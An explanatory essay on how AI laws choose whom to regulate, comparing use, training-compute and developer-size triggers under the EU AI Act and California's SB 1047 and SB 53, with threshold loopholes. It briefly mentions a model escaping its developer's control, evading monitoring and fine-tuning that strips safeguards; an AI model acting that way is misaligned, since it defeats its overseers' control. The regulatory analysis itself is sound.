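# Classifying AI risk by system or by developer

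## Regulating by use, by model or by developer

Almost all laws and official rules meant to limit harm from AI place extra duties, such as safety tests, incident reports or outside audits, on some systems or companies and few on the rest. Lawmakers can choose which ones to cover based on the AI system's purpose, the computing used to build it, or what it can do. They can also choose based on the size, past record or quality of safety work of the developer, the organisation that builds the system.

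These approaches can disagree about which developers should carry more duties. Suppose a small company trains a modest language model. It employs no security staff, has never checked whether the model helps people break into computers, and has already leaked customers' data twice. A large company trains a model with 200 times as much computing, gives outside experts weeks to look for dangerous behaviour, and guards the model closely. A rule based on computing would put more duties on the large company, while a rule based on past conduct would put more on the small one. Both answers have some merit, because risk depends on how much damage a system could do, which is probably greater for the large model, and on how likely that damage is, which is greater for the careless company.

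### Six tests

System-based classification assigns duties based on the properties of the AI system, while developer-based classification, which some authors call entity-based regulation, assigns them based on the properties of the organisation that develops it.

| Test | What it looks at | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use (system) | What the system is for | Software that screens job applicants carries duties; software that recommends films does not |
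| Training compute (system) | The arithmetic that went into training | A developer must notify the regulator of any model above 10^25 operations |
| Measured capability (system) | Results on tests of the model | A model that is good enough at finding security holes needs extra safeguards |
| Size (developer) | Revenue, spending, assets or staff | The rule covers firms that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
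| Record (developer) | Past incidents, violations, inspection results | A plant with recent violations gets more inspections |
| Maturity (developer) | An appraisal of processes, staff and safety culture | A firm with weak security procedures gets closer supervision |

The developer-based tests all assess the company but otherwise have little in common. A regulator learns almost nothing from a company's revenue about how careful it is. Its accident record and a close look at how it makes decisions are better evidence.

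The word "capability" can mislead when applied to developers. The capability that matters for safety rules is a developer's ability to build and run systems safely, not its technical strength. A company can be very good at training powerful models and bad at protecting them from theft. "Competence" is a clearer word for developers, which leaves "capability" for what a model can do.

Something close to a maturity test already exists outside the law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades AI companies' published safety policies criterion by criterion. Amazon scored 25% on whether it would pause development if it lacked adequate controls. In the passages quoted from its policy, Amazon promises only not to deploy such a model. No existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, according to *The Path for Federal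 Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

### Trigger and content

A rule has a trigger, which determines the systems or developers it covers, and content, which is what it requires of them. The usual trigger is a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group at the request of the state's governor, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to those for which some quantity exceeds a fixed value. American labour law, for instance, exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping.

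A law can use a feature of a model to decide whom it covers and still impose duties on the whole company, or the reverse. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, prefer triggers based on the developer, but they also describe a hybrid statute that applies to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations. Although that trigger depends on a model, the duties could cover the whole company, including how it vets staff, guards its training methods and runs its internal checks. Some dangers call for duties that broad. For example, a foreign government could steal a powerful training method from a company whose released models are all harmless. Conversely, a law could cover companies based on their spending and require each to publish an up-to-date description of how every model it offers is supposed to behave.

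The phrase "entity-based regulation" can refer to a rule's content or to its trigger. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial rules, defines it by content. In its terms, entity-based rules constrain a combination of activities at the level of the whole firm, while activity-based rules constrain one activity on its own. Ball and Ramakrishnan care about content too, but their main proposal concerns the trigger.

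How demanding a rule's duties should be depends on how accurately its trigger identifies risk. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that a crude trigger should lead only to light, provisional duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. The test results can then determine which more demanding safeguards the developer needs. On this view, regulators should use training compute as a first filter and rarely base final decisions on it.

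### Training compute

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and the computer measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, not the number performed per second.

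Each token costs about six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out the corrections. Hence the approximation that the European Commission (2025) gives for common large language models in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

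Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations. That is just below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25; several American measures use 10^26. Another two trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, though 13% more text would change little about what the model can do.

Developers can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. By the Commission's figures for one widely used Nvidia chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, half of it achieved), 10,000 chips would train the example model in about three weeks. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost roughly $7 million, an optimistic figure that covers chip rental but not staff or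 experiments.

The number is inexact because the Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin, so two honest engineers could put the example model on opposite sides of the threshold. People also disagree about what to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, since later refinement usually adds around 1% and developers repeat it constantly. The Commission counts nearly everything that adds to the model's abilities, including generating private training text, even text the developer discards. But when a developer distils a model, which means training it on the outputs of a "parent" model, the Commission doesn't count the parent's training. A developer could use 10^26 operations to train a parent, distil it into a small model, and for the small model count only its own training and the generation of the parent's outputs.

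### Proxies and their errors

Lawmakers can't directly measure the risk of a new model, so they use a proxy, something measurable that tends to go with risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that even imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and explain, and that they let companies better predict whether a rule will apply to them.

Compute is only indirectly related to risk. In Heim and Koessler's account, more compute tends to reduce a model's loss (its prediction error), lower loss tends to come with higher capability, and higher capability tends to bring more risk. All three relationships are loose. For example, capability on some tasks has fallen as models grew, and the harm a capable model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

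The link between training compute and capability has weakened further since they wrote. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers and does better the more computing it uses to do so. A count of training operations leaves out this computing, which is called inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing compute thresholds and found none that attaches a duty to inference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre that Heim co-wrote, accepts that the link between the main training run and capability has weakened, but still rates compute the best proxy available before a model's release. Compute can be the best proxy despite this weakness because the alternatives are also poor.

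Under-inclusion means missing risky cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1. It almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, but it beat many frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, at mathematics and coding.

The opposite error is over-inclusion, or catching harmless cases, and a fixed threshold becomes more prone to it as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A moving threshold that covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch about 14 to 16 a year. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a similar problem with American export rules of the 1990s, which defined supercomputers by their theoretical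 speed. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and officials had to raise it repeatedly until the measure became useless.

Other errors come from deliberate gaming, which means escaping a rule without becoming any safer. Toner and Fist, summarising a series of policy workshops, point to the American requirement that financial institutions report transactions above $10,000. Many people and businesses responded by splitting large transactions into smaller ones. An unusually large number of firms or products just below a threshold, known as bunching, suggests that somebody is avoiding the rule.

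### What a licence covers

A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. Registration is less demanding because it only requires reporting the facts. An authority that issues licences can refuse one, attach conditions to it or withdraw it.

A licence can apply to a product, an activity, or a person or firm. In aviation, the US regulator issues a type certificate to approve an aircraft's design and a production certificate to allow a manufacturer to build copies of it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses both as models for regulating AI, along with nuclear power, where a developer needs one permission to construct a reactor and another to operate it. For doctors and banks, the authority assesses the person or firm, and the licence then covers thousands of operations or loans that no official reviews individually.

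Proposals for licensing AI have mostly followed the product and activity patterns. *Certified Safe* (2024) examines a scheme that requires approval before development and again before deployment. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* considers licensing requirements for training a model, for releasing its weights (the trained parameters, which others can then copy and run) and for providing access through the developer's own servers. A developer licence, by contrast, would cover the company's next model before anyone knew what that model could do, so its effectiveness would depend on how well the authority could judge the company.

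### Five criteria for comparing tests

The same five questions apply to an operation count and a safety inspection, although the two are very different. Can anyone measure the quantity beforehand? Does it track risk? Can a developer evade it? What behaviour does it reward? Who decides the result?

Timing limits what a rule can require. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that a developer can estimate compute before training, can test capabilities only once the model exists, and learns the model's effects on the public only after release. A rule that waits for test results comes too late to govern the choice of training data. A rule based on the developer's spending last year can apply before training, because that figure is already in the accounts. A track record takes years to build, so a rule based on one needs a default for new companies.

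The same report questions whether ordinary size tests track risk. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed that a small organisation can build a hugely influential model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could also look small by head count when the report appeared in 2025. A test based on total revenue would cover a giant retailer that was only trying AI out. A test based only on AI research spending would exclude that retailer, but it would also exclude careless developers that spend little.

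Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade because, with a given method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. But methods change, and *Beyond Training* reports four ways to reach frontier capability from below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding a model, and using more compute for inference. So their argument rules out crude evasion better than it rules out inventive engineering. A developer could most obviously evade a test of developer size by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, and banking law has long addressed that tactic by looking at who controls them.

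Tests also affect the behavior of people who don't want to cheat. If discovering a dangerous capability triggers duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is especially harmful because the public depends on developers to find such dangers. A record test has a similar weakness, because it rewards developers for reporting few accidents as well as for having few. Under a maturity test, developers may get as much credit for good paperwork as for good practice.

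Some rules let developers decide for themselves whether they are covered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says an earlier AI rule in New York worked this way and met with widespread "null compliance", in which companies showed no sign of complying and outsiders could not tell whether they were breaking the rule or exempt from it. Compute is easier to check from outside, since the cloud company that rents out the chips can see roughly how much a customer has used. Judging a developer's maturity takes far more access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records and training processes and to interview staff, because risk arises from a company's software, hardware and management together. They also worry that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may drift into rubber-stamping, as auditors did in finance before the 2008 crisis.

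## The EU AI Act, which sorts by use and by training compute

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by their use and general-purpose models mainly by training compute. Both classifications can apply to one product. If a bank buys a hiring tool that runs on a large language model, the tool's seller has duties because hiring is a sensitive use, and the language model's developer has separate duties for the model itself.

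Most of these duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. The organisation that uses the system, here the bank, is the "deployer" and has fewer duties.

### Sorting by use

Article 5 of the Act originally banned eight practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and building face databases by scraping the internet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more bans, covering realistic sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent and child sexual abuse material.

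The new bans depend partly on how careful the provider is. A provider breaks them by selling either a system meant to produce such material or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Adding filters could therefore make an illegal image generator legal. This is the closest the use tiers come to testing the developer's practices.

The high-risk tier sits below the bans, and a system can enter it by two routes. Article 6(1) covers AI in products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must need an outside assessment. Article 6(2) covers stand-alone uses in the eight areas of Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and courts and elections.

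The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and meet requirements on accuracy and security. The provider must also confirm before sale that the system complies. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this check itself, and only biometric systems may need a check by an outside body.

Article 50 adds transparency duties that apply whether or not a use is high-risk. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine, AI-generated images and text must carry a machine-readable mark, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. A spam filter or a film recommender has almost no duties under any of these rules.

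### Providers that exempt themselves

Annex III describes whole areas of life, so on its own it would catch a lot of harmless software. A program that copies applicants' addresses into a spreadsheet is used in hiring, just like a program that rejects them. Article 6(3) therefore exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

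- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people isn't exempt, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work.

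The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, without needing prior approval from an official. It documents its assessment before putting the system on sale, registers the system in a public EU database, and hands over the assessment if a national authority asks.

This arrangement gives providers a reason to describe products narrowly. Under the Act, a system's "intended purpose" is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants, which is profiling and therefore high-risk. The company could replace the score with a summary of each applicant's qualifications, arranged under the headings in the job advertisement, and call this preparatory work to avoid the high-risk category. A busy recruiter might reject people based on the summaries just as quickly as on the scores, so the effect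 on applicants could be much the same.

If a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the customer becomes its provider under the EU AI Act, and the original company normally has to supply documents and technical access. Under the amended Article 25, the original company doesn't have to do this if it clearly specified that nobody should make such a change.

Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that mislabelled it to avoid the rules. But they have to notice the mislabelling first, and the Omnibus made that harder. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration of self-exempted systems. The final law kept the requirement but deleted two items from the form, including the provider's short summary of why it thinks its system is not high-risk. The public can still see which of the four conditions the provider relies on.

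The law guards against self-serving descriptions better for AI in regulated products than for systems under Annex III. The Omnibus lets the provider's stated purpose determine whether a component has a safety function, and it excludes components that serve only convenience or efficiency. But a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, whatever the provider calls it. Annex III has no equally simple test of consequences. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, which AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* summarises, cover the Article 6(3) exemption, whose scope will depend heavily on how strictly the final version interprets "preparatory".

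### What applies in December 2026

Nobody has yet had to use the self-exemption, because the high-risk rules do not apply until the end of 2027. The Omnibus postponed them. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were due in August 2025, and, as the European Commission explains, the standards bodies missed that date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the text of the Omnibus give these dates:

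| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The original eight bans; measures to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| The two new bans; marking of generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
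| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, the bans, transparency duties and rules for general-purpose models are in force, but the hiring tool in the earlier example is not yet subject to the duties for high-risk systems.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, so it may never have to comply. Under the Omnibus, selling one unit before the deadline also exempts every later unit of the same type and model. Providers can therefore avoid the duties by launching early and leaving the design alone, which is a poor incentive for software that needs regular repair. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

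### Relief for smaller companies

The Act considers a developer's size mostly to decide how burdensome a duty should be. A four-person company that sells software for screening job applicants is the provider of a high-risk system, just as a large company selling the same software is.

The Act eases some requirements for small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff and limited revenue or assets, and since the Omnibus also for "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff. Both groups may use a simplified form for technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size. For most breaches, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for these companies it is the lower of the two. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would therefore risk a fine of up to €3 million instead of €15 million.

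The law still requires the same level of protection from every provider, so a small company shouldn't be able to sell a more dangerous product. Small and medium-sized firms can meet parts of the quality-management duty in a simplified way, but only if they have no partner or linked enterprises. This prevents a company from using the simplified rules by putting a risky product in a small subsidiary. None of these provisions makes relief depend on a firm's record or safety practices.

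### The presumption at 10^25 operations

The second classification exists because a general-purpose model has no single use. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

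Providers of models "with systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. According to the European Commission, most of these providers have signed a code of practice that explains how to do this.

Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that it has these capabilities, and it is up to the provider to argue otherwise.

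The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of knowing that it will. This can happen before training ends, since a company has to reserve computing capacity in advance. With the notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the compute used. For example, it might show that a training run failed and produced a model far behind the leaders on standard tests. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model keeps its status, and the provider must wait at least six months to request a reassessment. This procedure lets the Commission exclude models that the threshold wrongly captures, case by case and at the provider's expense.

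The compute threshold can also miss models that pose systemic risk, and a provider below it has no reason to come forward. The Commission can therefore designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria: the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, and the model's reach. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The list does not include the developer's past incidents or the quality of its safety work.

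On paper, then, designation can cover a small but dangerous model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that it can do much in practice, because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has limited staff. Caputo thinks the power works as long as a few well-known companies make all the leading models, because officials can watch those companies. If many firms can make leading models with less computing, officials will need a cutoff to decide which models to examine, and 10^25 is the only one they have.

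### Changing someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data. If each of them counted as the provider of a new model, thousands of small firms would face heavy paperwork. The Commission's guidelines therefore treat a company that modifies a model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

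If the original model took 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train, the cutoff for a modification is 8 × 10^24. A modifier that can't find out the original figure instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. That much computing costs a little over $2 million, at the price given earlier of roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations. A modifier that exceeds the cutoff is responsible only for its own changes.

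Very little fine-tuning uses close to a third of the original model's training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that it typically takes under 1%, and sometimes under 0.01%. Most fine-tuning only adjusts how a model uses the abilities it already has, which is a good reason to exempt it. But the paper also cites a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. Anyone who used that method, or who removed a model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning, would stay far below the threshold. The one-third rule is therefore better at identifying companies that have in effect trained a new model than at identifying dangerous modifications.

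### How well compute still tracks capability

Models are trained in two main stages. The first is pretraining, the next-token prediction described earlier, and the model's average error in this stage is called the pretraining loss. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that worked. Compute thresholds date from when pretraining used nearly all the computing and produced nearly all of the model's ability.

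Data that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 show how far ability can now move without any change in pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news item, tabulates some of it, with scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
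| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below o1 and o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

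These figures are about loss, while the European threshold counts operations, so they only partly undermine the threshold. The Act's count includes compute used for reinforcement learning, so a developer that uses a lot of compute on it will have a higher total, but the count excludes inference compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up at about the time developers expanded both reinforcement learning and inference compute. Because these changes came within a few months of each other, nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Progress did not speed up on one of Epoch's four measures, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

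On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with far fewer. They included models that advanced the state of the art. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress and warns that a 10^26 threshold, the figure in several American measures, can miss strong models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN says the totals include reinforcement learning, and another participant points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

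The European threshold of 10^25 operations works better than the American figure of 10^26, because a model can use much less than 10^26 operations and still exceed the European threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic itself has recommended 10^25 for large developers. But if algorithms keep improving, capable models will fall below that number too. The Commission can change the threshold, but it would have to choose between raising it to exempt the growing number of ordinary models above it and lowering it to cover efficient new ones.

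OpenAI's data also suggest that efficiency is improving quickly, though this is harder to establish. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, plots the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code and fits two straight lines, which meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If compute did not grow to match, each operation must now reduce the loss by more. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

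In a more ordinary explanation of the sudden drop, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained on a bigger scale. If so, some of the drop comes from more compute, and compute is a better proxy than the steep line suggests. OpenAI's loss curve alone can't settle this, because it doesn't show how many operations each model's training took.

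Broad capability scores don't show a matching break. On 5 December, METR suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use long outputs, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. This could explain why capability rose between GPT-4o and o3 while loss stayed flat, and why loss fell sharply in 2026 without a similar jump in capability scores. A regulator watching either measure alone would have misjudged the pace of progress at least once.

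In January 2025 Caputo argued that pretraining might be reaching its limits, mainly for lack of good data, and that laws based on it would become less effective. The same evidence shows that pretraining has since improved faster than before. But more efficient pretraining still threatens the threshold, because it makes compute a less reliable measure of capability, just as reasoning does.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested using loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits that companies would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough. A legal trigger could in principle use loss too. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, values loss as a research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it misses reinforcement learning and developers can shift it by changing the training mix or the test format.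 A cap on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier route. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, would combine several measures, including general capability and the ability to evade monitoring. That would track risk better, but it would lose the main advantage of compute, which a developer can calculate before the model exists.

### How many models are above the thresholds

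Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models the presumption covers. Pistillo and Villalobos used the public database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, to count around 20 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024 and none known to exceed 10^26. Epoch had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, still gave the number as "30+" in 2026, which is probably too low by now.

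Such counts can be too low or too high because companies rarely publish their training compute. Outsiders miss some models and overestimate the compute used for others, as McCandlish says they have generally done for Claude. The Commission should know more, because providers have to notify it. But voters and competitors have little information for checking whether a company should have notified the Commission.

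### Four loopholes and their repairs

A developer can also end up below the threshold by taking a cheaper route to the same ability. Pistillo and Villalobos analyse the same four routes that *Beyond Training* listed, and they estimate how much training compute each saves and how the law could count it:

| Route | Estimated effect | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Extra training equal to about 15% of the original compute gives a detectable general improvement | Count fine-tuning once it passes 15% |
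| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | Up to about ten times less compute | Adjust the count for a saving of up to ten times |
| Expanding a smaller model into a larger one | 20% to 76% less compute | Add the saving back |
| Using more compute to answer | 100 to 1,000 times more per answer can replace about 100 times more in training | Include this computing in the assessment |

The 15% figure comes from a short calculation. In the data they use, pretraining loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, and repeated measurements vary by about 1%. A drop of 2% is therefore large enough to be a real improvement and not noise. The extra compute that produces it is:

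0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more than the original, which they round up to 15%. This is less than half of the Commission's one-third threshold, so their rule would cover more modifiers. But the rule is based on the smallest detectable improvement, which need not be dangerous. It also relies on loss, so it would miss the kind of gain that separates o3 from GPT-4o.

A single correction factor works poorly for distillation. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. In another case the reduction was 50-fold. Multiplying every distilled model's count by ten would bring a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations up to 2 × 10^25, above the European threshold. That factor is far too high for the first group and too low for the second. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that such estimates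 come from experiments designed for other purposes. The Commission's rule avoids correction factors by not counting the parent model's training.

The computing used to answer questions is the hardest to include, because the developer doesn't fix it when training ends. One customer may let a model work on a problem for a few seconds and another for a whole day. Once the weights are public, the developer can't see how much computing is used. A rule could require testing the model with a standard amount of computing, but that would make it a capability test, much like those that AI companies already use in their own safety policies.

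Developers may never use some of these routes to evade the law deliberately. Computing is expensive, so they look for ways to use less of it whether or not a law counts operations. A regulator who searched only for cheating would miss most of the problem. The repairs would also turn a simple count into one that lawyers and experts argue over, because each correction factor needs an estimate that engineers can dispute.

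### Rules for applications alone

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), which has also appeared in the journal PNAS, gives lawmakers a reason to be careful about responding to these problems by regulating only the uses of AI models. It models a game between a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for one use, such as medicine.

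In the first stage of the game, a regulator sets a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both. The two companies then agree how to divide the revenue. Next, the developer chooses how much to invest in the technology's safety and performance. Finally, the specialist invests in improving it further and sells it. A product that is safer and performs better earns more.

A weak safety minimum that binds only the specialist can make the final product less safe than it would be with no rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a rule the developer builds in six units of safety and the specialist adds one, for a total of seven. The developer builds in that much because the specialist would not make up for a less safe starting point, and both would lose sales. If the law requires the specialist to bring the total to five, the developer can cut its contribution to two,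 knowing that the specialist must add the other three to sell anything. The total then falls from seven to five. A minimum of eight would have raised safety, and a suitable minimum for both companies could also raise it. In some cases both companies earn more under a rule that binds both, because each can count on the other to do its share.

The result shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. In the model, safety is a single quantity that everyone can observe, and the regulator always punishes violations. Real regulators struggle to measure a language model's safety, and a developer that sells to thousands of specialists can't easily tailor its investment to the rules that bind one of them. Reputation and fear of lawsuits may also keep a developer from cutting back.

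The AI Act has rules at both levels, which is broadly in line with the game's results, but they are uneven. Until December 2027, the duties on the largest models apply but those on high-risk uses do not. After that, a hiring tool built on a model trained with less than 10^25 operations will be in nearly the same position as the harmful case in the game. Its seller will have to meet safety requirements, while the model's developer, unless the Commission designates the model, will have to provide little more than documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

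## California's laws, from a compute test to a revenue test

Like the EU, California first based its test on training compute, then moved towards the size of the developer. A 2024 bill covered models based on the amount and cost of the computing used to train them. A 2025 law puts its main duties on companies with large revenues, and a December 2026 bill would use research spending instead. California has unusual influence over the industry because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

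### The bill that Newsom vetoed

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, better known as SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. In June 2024 its author, state senator Scott Wiener, added a condition that the training must also have cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing.

At the price given earlier, roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26. At first, the cost condition would therefore have exempted only models slightly above the compute threshold. But if the price of computing halved, a model could use almost 2.9 × 10^26 operations before it cost $100 million. The price has fallen for decades, so the condition would have exempted larger and larger models. It was still a test of the model, though a training bill of $100 million is also some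 evidence of the developer's wealth.

The Senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final bill in September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model.

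Sorting by use, as the EU's high-risk tier does, would have addressed the complaint about basic functions. The complaint about small models is harder to address, because someone would have to test a great many of them to find the dangerous ones.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, didn't solve either problem. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and still applies regardless of what a model is for. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for which companies it covered, but SB 53 changed the requirements more than the coverage. It dropped much of what companies had disliked in SB 1047, including outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a duty to be able to shut a model down, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains.

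### Two tiers of developer

The full text of SB 53 is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws. The law has applied since January 2026. It defines two kinds of company:

- A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations.
- A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

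The operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that only adjusts another firm's model probably isn't a frontier developer, because the definition refers to the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. Only listed kinds of incident count, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

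| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a frontier model | Publish basic facts, such as its intended uses and restrictions | Also publish a summary of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety plan | No duty | Publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it and review it every year |
| Using frontier models inside the company | No duty | Send the state a summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months |
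| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | The same |
| Employees who report dangers | No retaliation or gagging contracts | Also provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Fines under the law's main chapter | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

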